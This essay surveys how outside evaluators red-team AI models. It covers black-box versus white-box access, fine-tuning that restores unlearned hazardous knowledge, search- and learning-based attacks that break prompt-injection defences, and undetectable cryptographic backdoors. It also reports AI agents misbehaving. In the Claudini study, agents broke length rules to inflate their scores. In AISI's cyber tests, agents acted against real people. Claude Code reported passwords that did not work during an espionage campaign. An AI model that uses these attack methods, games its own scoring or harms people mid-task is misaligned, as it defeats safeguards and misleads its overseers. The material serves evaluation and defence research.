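Their first premise is that a black-box tester searches less efficiently. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so testers have to guess which ones are worth trying. Access to the weights lets them compute gradients, which improve the guesses. For example, an image classifier that reads 224-by-224-pixel pictures in three colours takes 150,528 numbers as input. The simplest black-box method for estimating how a small change to each number would affect the result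 needs a separate query for each one. Someone with the weights can calculate all 150,528 effects in a single backward pass through the network.

The advantage is smaller for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so gradients can only indicate which words to swap. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that people have written some of the most effective attacks by hand. But black-box and gradient-based searches find different failures. Black-box attacks often read like ordinary language, while the best gradient-based attacks tend to look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models of the time began as gibberish strings that researchers had found using open-weight models. A black-box tester who never develops attacks on a substitute model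 may therefore be weaker than the black-box attackers the tester is meant to represent.

A black-box tester also can't explain the failures he finds. When an attack works, he doesn't know whether a filter missed it or the model's training was at fault. Asking the model doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they made them.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. He can compare thousands of pairs of answers and still not rule out a difference in the next pair. With access to the model's activations, he can train a small classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't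 tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than any number of matching answers, although a more powerful classifier might have found what the first one missed. Engineers need an explanation of the model's behavior to repair the system, but a red team doesn't if it only wants to know whether the subscriber can get his answer.

The last premise is that a black-box tester can't tell general robustness from a patch for known attacks. Suppose Anna finds 50 prompts that work and sends them to the company, and a month later all 50 fail. The company may have taught the model to recognise a dangerous request in any wording, or only to recognise those 50 prompts. Anna's second test scores zero either way. Casper and colleagues warn that training on known failures can leave the underlying problem in place, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's behaviour on those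 cases alone.

This premise is a little too strong, because Anna can write new attacks and keep them secret until the test. If those fail too, a narrow patch becomes a less likely explanation. But her new attacks will probably be more like her old ones than like a stranger's. The new attacks also can't show whether the model has lost the dangerous knowledge or has only stopped revealing it. Fine-tuning can help settle that, because if a few dozen training examples restore a whole field of knowledge, the model almost certainly had it all along.

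### Documents, code and internal results

Casper and colleagues also introduced the term **outside-the-box access**, which means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system. It covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. It is separate from white-box access, not a level above it. An evaluator can have either the documents or the weights without the other, just as Dana had stolen the weights and Emil knew the filter.

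This information helps evaluators choose their tests. If they know what the developer has already tried, they can try something else, and a description of the filter lets a red team play the part of Emil. Documents can also point to problems that nobody would have thought to look for. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced a model's training data knows which social biases to check for. Researchers who read through widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to code mostly saves time, because setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months of experiments, which the developer has usually done already.

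Documents describe the system the developer meant to build, so someone still has to check them against the running system, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail.

### Does changing a model predict what prompts will do?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether altering a model can reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody has tried yet. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process known as **unlearning**. They used eight unlearning methods, saved the model at eight points during training with each, and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

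They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six were **tampering attacks**, of which two altered the numbers inside the model as it ran and four altered its weights. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
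|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting would have passed almost any test that used only prompts. The best of five prompt attacks raised the model's score by 2 percentage points, while tampering raised it by 40, nearly to its original level. The one method that resisted tampering badly damaged the model, cutting its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12. Restoring the knowledge also took little training. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step added more than 25 points with six of the eight methods.

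These results matter directly for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its pre-release red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

For a closed model, tampering is a useful test if it can warn of prompts that will work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers from AISI then used a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand unfamiliar prompts too.

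A model that fails under fine-tuning may still hold up well against prompts. Across all eight methods, tampering brought the attack success rate to between 57% and 71% for every model except the damaged one, including some that prompts had hardly affected. Fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate of the danger but ranks the models poorly. Milder tampering ranked them better, as success rates for attacking the activations, deleting the less important weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all rose and fell with those of prompt attacks.

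Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with four prompt attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%. This is a useful gain, but prompt attacks alone already explained most of the variation.

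All the models descended from one small model, and none was behind a filter. Eight versions of one method also provide much less evidence than eight independent tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment with nine models built mainly to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. The "unfamiliar" prompt attacks were existing methods that the defences had not trained against, so the experiment did not test attacks invented years later.

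The study compares two attacker powers, writing prompts and changing the model, which is not quite the same as comparing black-box with white-box testing. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients and a third used word probabilities, neither of which a black-box tester has. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but a tester who is only allowed to read the weights could not have run the model-changing attacks, which were the most effective in the study.

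### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving wider access, because each additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays a warning from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a small research group is unlikely to protect its copy any better.

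Casper and colleagues reply that the weights need not leave the developer's servers. An evaluator could send a program through an interface, have it run on the real model, and receive only the results. They call this **de facto white-box access**. In one version, evaluators develop their tests on a mock model they can inspect completely, then submit the tests to run on the real one.

But the results can reveal the model's weights. A network multiplies each activation by a weight, so if the interface returns an activation of 2 and a product of 6, the weight must be 3. An evaluator who collected enough of these pairs could rebuild the model. The interface therefore has to limit what it returns, and Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an unsolved problem.

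Alternatively, evaluators can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to nuclear sites. Working on site allows almost any test, but somebody has to pay for the travel, the room and the supervision.

Trade secrets are a separate worry, because even an honest auditor may remember a developer's ideas and take them to a competitor. Financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality clauses, written terms for each job and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. They concede that, without new laws, a company may find it harder to enforce such rules on outside auditors than on its own staff.

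Engineers' time probably costs more than computing, which is another reason for evaluators to ask for the developer's code. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

Evaluators also have to keep their own tests under control. During a cyber test that began in July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. OpenAI reported that AISI had identified 19 incidents, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No weights leaked, and the same incidents could have happened with ordinary black-box access. But a developer considering sharing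 a model with its safeguards removed will reasonably ask how the evaluator will contain it.

### What access evaluators get

In 2025, AISI attacked two OpenAI systems, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters. It also worked with both companies on fixes. AISI reported that its biosecurity tests with them revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

Some evaluators now get more access than customers do, but much less than full white-box access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. This gave METR partial inside information and a little outside-the-box access, but the listed items did not include weights or gradients. METR signed a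 non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Evaluators who accept wider access may therefore have less freedom to report their results than ordinary subscribers.

Specialists in biological risk tested the same model first without the interface's safeguards and then, after a limited release, with them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model without safeguards occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of which mutations might help a virus cause a pandemic. Testing with and without safeguards partly answers Casper and colleagues' complaint that black-box testers can't study a system's components separately, and developers can allow such testing without releasing any weights.

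Much of this depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make them share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Butcher, Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI regained access after 17 days.

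Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The code also calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer largely decides, at least initially, what access is adequate, so a company could probably comply without showing an outsider its weights.

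### What a pass establishes

If a red team makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

Even an attack with a 0.1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success, the red team would need about 58,000 failures and no successes. In general, this level of assurance takes about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker can make. A developer can run enough tests to cover a subscriber who sends a few hundred prompts, but covering an attacker who can send hundreds of thousands would be very expensive.

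Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those the team tried. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that an attacker with a similar toolkit would need to spend thousands of dollars, and many attackers would give up or switch to Grok. It is much weaker evidence about what an expert with a new idea could do. No number of failed attempts can prove that a system has no reliable jailbreak, though finding one would disprove it.

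We also learn little from a black-box pass about attackers with more knowledge or power than the tester had. The model with representation rerouting resisted prompts almost perfectly, but a little fine-tuning restored much of its knowledge. This may never matter to a company that keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, which the black-box test didn't cover.

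## Is white-box testing enough?

Testing with prompts alone can miss weaknesses that a tester could find with access to the model's internals. One remedy is to test every system against the strongest attacker imaginable. The argument is that an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so a system that withstands someone who knows everything about it also withstands the subscriber, the thief and Emil, and testers don't need to test it against each of them separately.

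The argument holds for the best possible attacks. Let *B* be the set of attacks open to someone with black-box access, and *W* the set open to someone with white-box access and the same goal, power and attempt budget. Every attack in *B* is also in *W*. If s(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, then

max s(*a*) over *B* ≤ max s(*a*) over *W*.

But testers don't know the right-hand side. They try a few attacks from *W* and report the highest success rate they find, which may be far below the maximum and even below the left-hand side. Suppose an auditor reads the weights of the chat assistant that Ben attacked, runs one gradient-based search, and gets forbidden answers to 5 of the 100 requests. Ben got answers to 40 using only prompts, which the auditor could also have sent but didn't think of.

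The inequality also depends on equal budgets. A week of white-box testing is a poor guide to what a criminal with black-box access can do in a year.

### Defences that only stopped the test

This problem appeared early in research on image classifiers. By 2018 the standard white-box test was a gradient attack, which changes a picture in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. Several new defences seemed to resist it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness.

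Seven of the nine defences relied on what the researchers called **obfuscated gradients**. The pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the gradients no longer led to them. Some defences added a step before the classifier that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Some altered each picture at random, so the gradient from one run was misleading for the next. In others, the computation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

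The researchers worked around each obstacle, for example by replacing a step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly, without making larger changes to the pictures than the defences had claimed to withstand. On a standard collection of small photographs, where an ordinary classifier gets 95% right when nobody attacks, four of the defences were left with between 0% and 9%. (Those figures are for each defence alone. The inventors of some had proposed combining them with other training.)

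One defence, **adversarial training**, did produce results consistent with its inventors' claims. It attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each altered picture, which approximates the two-level problem of the leader-follower game. The classifier still got 47% of the attacked photographs right.

Athalye and colleagues also used the dominance argument to check the tester. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack on the same system, the white-box attack must be a poor one, because the white-box attacker could have used the black-box attack too. An attack is also suspect if allowing larger changes doesn't raise its success rate, or if it still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on its changes. The auditor who got 5 answers can apply the first check. Once she hears that Ben got 40, she should conclude that her search was weak,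 not that the model is robust.

### Twelve defences for language models

Seven years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues found that people who tested defences for language models had largely forgotten this lesson. They write that most tests used either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Of the 12 defences they attacked, three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two depend on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

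They had four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the weights to decide which words of a prompt to change.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model gets a score for each attempt and its own weights change so that it scores better.
- In search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts so far.
- The last family was people, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

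For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Most attack success rates were above 90%, and reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, did little better than the free filters.

The rate also depends heavily on the model behind the defence. The table shows the share of prompt injection scenarios in which a search of up to 800 queries found a successful attack.

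| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting, which adds markers to the prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON, a secret check | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in three quarters of scenarios. A static test would have given that model a perfect score. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the search's success rates on GPT-5 Mini, since they ran it only once per scenario. PIGuard resisted best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini-based agent completed from 74% to 39%. Zhou and colleagues measured the same kind of loss when they prepared a spam filter for too strong an attacker.

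People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and at least one person broke each of the 29, although the participants didn't know which defences they faced. But this compares a single run of a program with a crowd. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A crowd can succeed even when nearly all its members fail. In one challenge with MELON and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions worked.

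### Why full knowledge did not give the best attack

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend the other three families of attack. Their own experiments give little support for that ranking, because they tried a gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their view rests more on earlier experience with gradient attacks, which are slow and need a lot of tuning. The best-known one uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens. When the search-based attack broke a scenario, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

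Attackers with the most information have no clear lead because they still have to search for prompts that work. A model's weights determine its response to every possible prompt, but there are too many prompts to check them all, and gradients are less useful for searching through text than through images. Gradient attacks also need a goal that a formula can score, usually the probability that the model will produce a particular piece of text. A model that begins its reply with that text may still go on to write something useless to a criminal.

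The most successful attacks were grey-box, meaning the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. In the reinforcement learning tests, the attacker model received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and its score often used the target's output probabilities. The search used each filter's confidence that an attempt was malicious.

One experiment measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker against a defence called MELON. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions must have come from the text it read and not from the user. With the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with the paper and implementation details. The improvement came from a description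 of the defence, which is the kind of knowledge that Emil has and Dana lacks. A company that gives its red team the weights but not the design documents may be withholding the more useful of the two.

Gradient attacks have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, tried to invent better attacks. An agent began with more than 30 published methods and their results. It then wrote a new method, tested it and studied the result, repeating this about 100 times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters other models' inputs and outputs. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got 48% past the filter. The best new methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it with the same computing budget.

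The filter and the attacker's access to it had not changed. An auditor who tried every published method would have measured a success rate of 48% and missed an attack that worked 80% of the time. The agents didn't need a fundamentally new idea, because most of their progress came from combining and tuning old ones. *Claudini* therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what such agents can find, and argues that no new defence is credible until it has survived an attack of this kind. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so an agent built on a current one would probably do better.

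The experiment doesn't show that gradients are now the best method. The new attacks also made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, print a chosen word in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best older method. But Nasr and colleagues had already broken that model in 96% of scenarios without gradients, and their attacker had to make it carry out a harmful action rather than print a word.

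Automated attackers can also make attacks look more effective than they are. When one of the agents could find no more improvements within the rules, it began to use longer attack strings than allowed. This improved its score during development but didn't help on new requests. Nasr and colleagues saw similar behaviour and checked their successful attacks by hand.

### The weights are not the whole system

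Even a perfect search of a model's weights would measure only the model. Anthropic's June system card gives an example from tests in which an agent browsing the web encounters planted instructions. The tests covered 129 scenarios, with attacks by professional red-teamers and 10 attempts in each. Anthropic ran them without safeguards, with its then-current safeguards, and with an updated set. The table shows the share of the planted instructions the agent encountered that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used extended thinking.

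| Model | No safeguards | Existing safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 6.5% (25) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.5% (5) | 0.08% (1) |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% (19) | 2.0% (8) | 0% (0) |

In tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 appeared slightly safer than Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview appeared much safer than both. With the existing safeguards, Opus 4.8 was the safest, and attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8. Equivalent safeguards reduced the success rate by a factor of about 60 for Opus 4.8 but less than 5 for Mythos 5. The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on the model it protects, so testers can't measure the model and the safeguards separately and multiply the results.

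How much safeguards help also depends on the task. In the coding test with Shade, they hardly changed the attack success rate for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, they reduced the rate from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the agent worked with a screen.

The 0% for Mythos 5 should be read with some caution. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards because the existing ones did poorly, then tested them on the same 129 scenarios. This resembles Anna's second test, in which the company had already seen her prompts. Even with new scenarios, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A stronger test would let the red-teamers study the new safeguards and write new attacks.

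The 29.7% is still useful. Anthropic leaves the safeguards out of most of its agent tests to see what the model itself does. The higher figure applies if an attacker gets past the safeguards, or if Dana runs her stolen copy without them. It would overstate the risk to someone who browses the web with the complete product.

### When anyone can download the weights

Open-weight models do face white-box attackers, most of whom can also retrain the model. A realistic test therefore has to include retraining as well as reading the weights.

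OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could, and they give a complete profile of the attacker. The attacker wants as much help as possible with biological or cyber attacks, has the weights, and is an expert in reinforcement learning. He can retrain the model on data he has collected and connect it to tools. He has computing time worth millions of dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

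A short period of further training that rewarded compliance reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left the model's general abilities intact. This training had its largest effect on a test with long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, human experts scored about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts. The retrained model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

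To judge whether this was dangerous, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two were about equal on average.

Retraining the model on 264 practice hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. Tampering can quickly restore an ability that safety training has hidden, but adding an ability the model lacks is harder.

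More attempts would have helped the attacker here. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker who searches published code for flaws could make that many attempts on his own computer, but one who breaks into a live network would risk discovery.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then released the models.

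This was a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, which is what developers of open-weight models had usually reported. OpenAI also had better training tools than almost any attacker. But the result is only the best that one team achieved, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. They had little training data, connected the model to only basic tools, and did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Later attackers can use better methods on the same weights, which OpenAI can't take back.

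The comparison with existing models has another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. If each new open-weight model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

An attack may also fail only because the tester chose the wrong settings, such as how fast to retrain the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by trying a range of settings for every combination of attack and model. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

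A test may not need many attacks if they differ from one another. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, Che and colleagues found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked. Attacks of the same type tended to succeed on the same models, so adding a fifth prompt attack to four similar ones would probably reveal little. This finding has the same limits as the experiments.

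### Backdoors that inspection can't find

In the cases so far, a better attack could always have improved the test, but with some backdoors no practical amount of testing would be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With this key it can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

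One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The dishonest company adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Otherwise, the model works normally. This method works on any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no feasible number of queries will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

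An auditor who can read the weights may notice the extra component, although she still can't work out an input that would trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that leaves nothing to notice. It works in a simple type of network that classifies an input *x* by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)).

The company is supposed to draw the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random and then train only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest company instead picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that it looks random but *gᵢ*·*k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the total, which turns a rejected loan into an approved one.

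Without *k*, no efficient program can tell the dishonest network from an honest one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

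White-box access is therefore weaker than omniscience, because an auditor can have every weight and still not know the key *k*, which the omniscient attacker of game theory knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definition requires an efficient program that turns one attacker's information into another's. No such program turns these weights into *k*, so the dominance argument doesn't apply to the auditor.

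Both networks have a single hidden layer whose random weights are never trained, whereas developers train every layer of a chat model. The result therefore doesn't prove that a frontier model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who reads its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The cosine backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get *k*.

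The signature backdoor works in any model, and seeing it in use doesn't help anyone else trigger it. The company can also build the network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, never changes it. A customer could instead demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. For the cosine backdoor, that proof would have to cover the source of the random numbers, which is the only thing the company tampers with.

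These backdoors require control over the training process or the finished weights. A propagandist who can only put text on the web has less power, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common form of poisoning can't hide a backdoor in this way. The proof covers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through labelled examples, some with the harmful response and others with a normal one. The attacker can install the rule only if training can learn it from these examples. If 1,000 examples are enough, a defender with 1,000 of her own can learn the rule too, by running the same training.

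Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof does not cover an attacker who also tailors the training texts to a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen the backdoor in use may lack.

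## How do real attackers differ from the attacker in the two-player model?

The attacker in the two-player model is one person who uses the best available attack against a single system. Real attackers are often less capable, but there are many of them, they share results, and they may prepare part of an attack using a system that nobody is testing. A test based on the model can therefore overestimate some attackers and underestimate others, and giving its one attacker more knowledge or more attempts won't correct both errors.

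### Attackers who guess

At a seminar on machine learning security in 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no real incident in which an attacker had used gradients or the finely altered inputs that researchers study. This is weak evidence on its own, because a victim may never learn how an attack worked.

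Further data comes from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing sites, the fake pages that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

The sample could miss attackers who compute gradients, though, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Such attackers would aim for pages that the detector classifies as legitimate with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

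A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to see how the system reacts. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer on Facebook may have no immediate signal to learn from, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer found out at once whether each message had got through.

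In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise. Ranking teams by queries rewards patience, but a criminal whose site may be offline by tomorrow would probably prefer the faster method. Researchers rarely account for an attacker's time or money. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included the attacker's own labour.

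These findings are several years old, and automated attackers such as FAR.AI's toolkit and the agents in *Claudini* have since reduced the skill an attack requires. An attacker who doesn't understand gradients can now ask an AI agent to run the search.

Yet even well-funded attackers may keep to simple methods if those work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's hacking tools were mostly standard open-source programs. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. They got Claude's help by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that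 were testing defences, which any amateur could also have done.

A gradient search would probably not find that lie. An ideal optimiser would use it if it were the best attack available, but a red team that only runs optimisation algorithms may never try it. Tests should therefore include crude tricks even when they are meant to represent a much cleverer attacker.

### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to their systems. They compared the answers with the requirements of six well-studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, copying a model through its answers, and two ways of extracting facts about the training data.

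The conditions for all six attacks occur in practice, but researchers tend to give the attacker too much access. In papers on poisoning, he can alter a larger share of the training data than companies usually expose, and in papers on black-box evasion and model copying, he gets more queries than a real attacker would. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed their systems were.

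The researchers left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so their result about queries doesn't apply to a public chat service, where an attempt may cost 5 cents. The three companies described below, which copied Claude's answers, made over 16 million exchanges with it. A limit of 1,000 queries might be generous for someone attacking a bank's private fraud detector but far too low for someone copying a chat model.

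### Many attackers and one defence

Companies face many attackers at once. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic uses for groups it tracks.

Game theorists represent this variety by giving the leader-follower game many followers, or one follower of unknown **type**. A type is a combination of payoffs and available actions, much like an attacker profile. The leader commits to a defence knowing roughly how common each type is, and each type then makes its own best response.

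Suppose the company with two filters faces attackers who each know only one trick and have one attempt. If 80% of them know trick 1, the company should run only filter B, which stops that trick. The company then loses 10 only to the remaining 20%, an average of 2 per attack. The table shows the average loss per attack for two mixes of attackers and for a single attacker who knows both tricks and chooses between them after seeing the company's policy.

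| Defence | 80% know trick 1, 20% know trick 2 | 30% know trick 1, 70% know trick 2 | One attacker who knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Filter B | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
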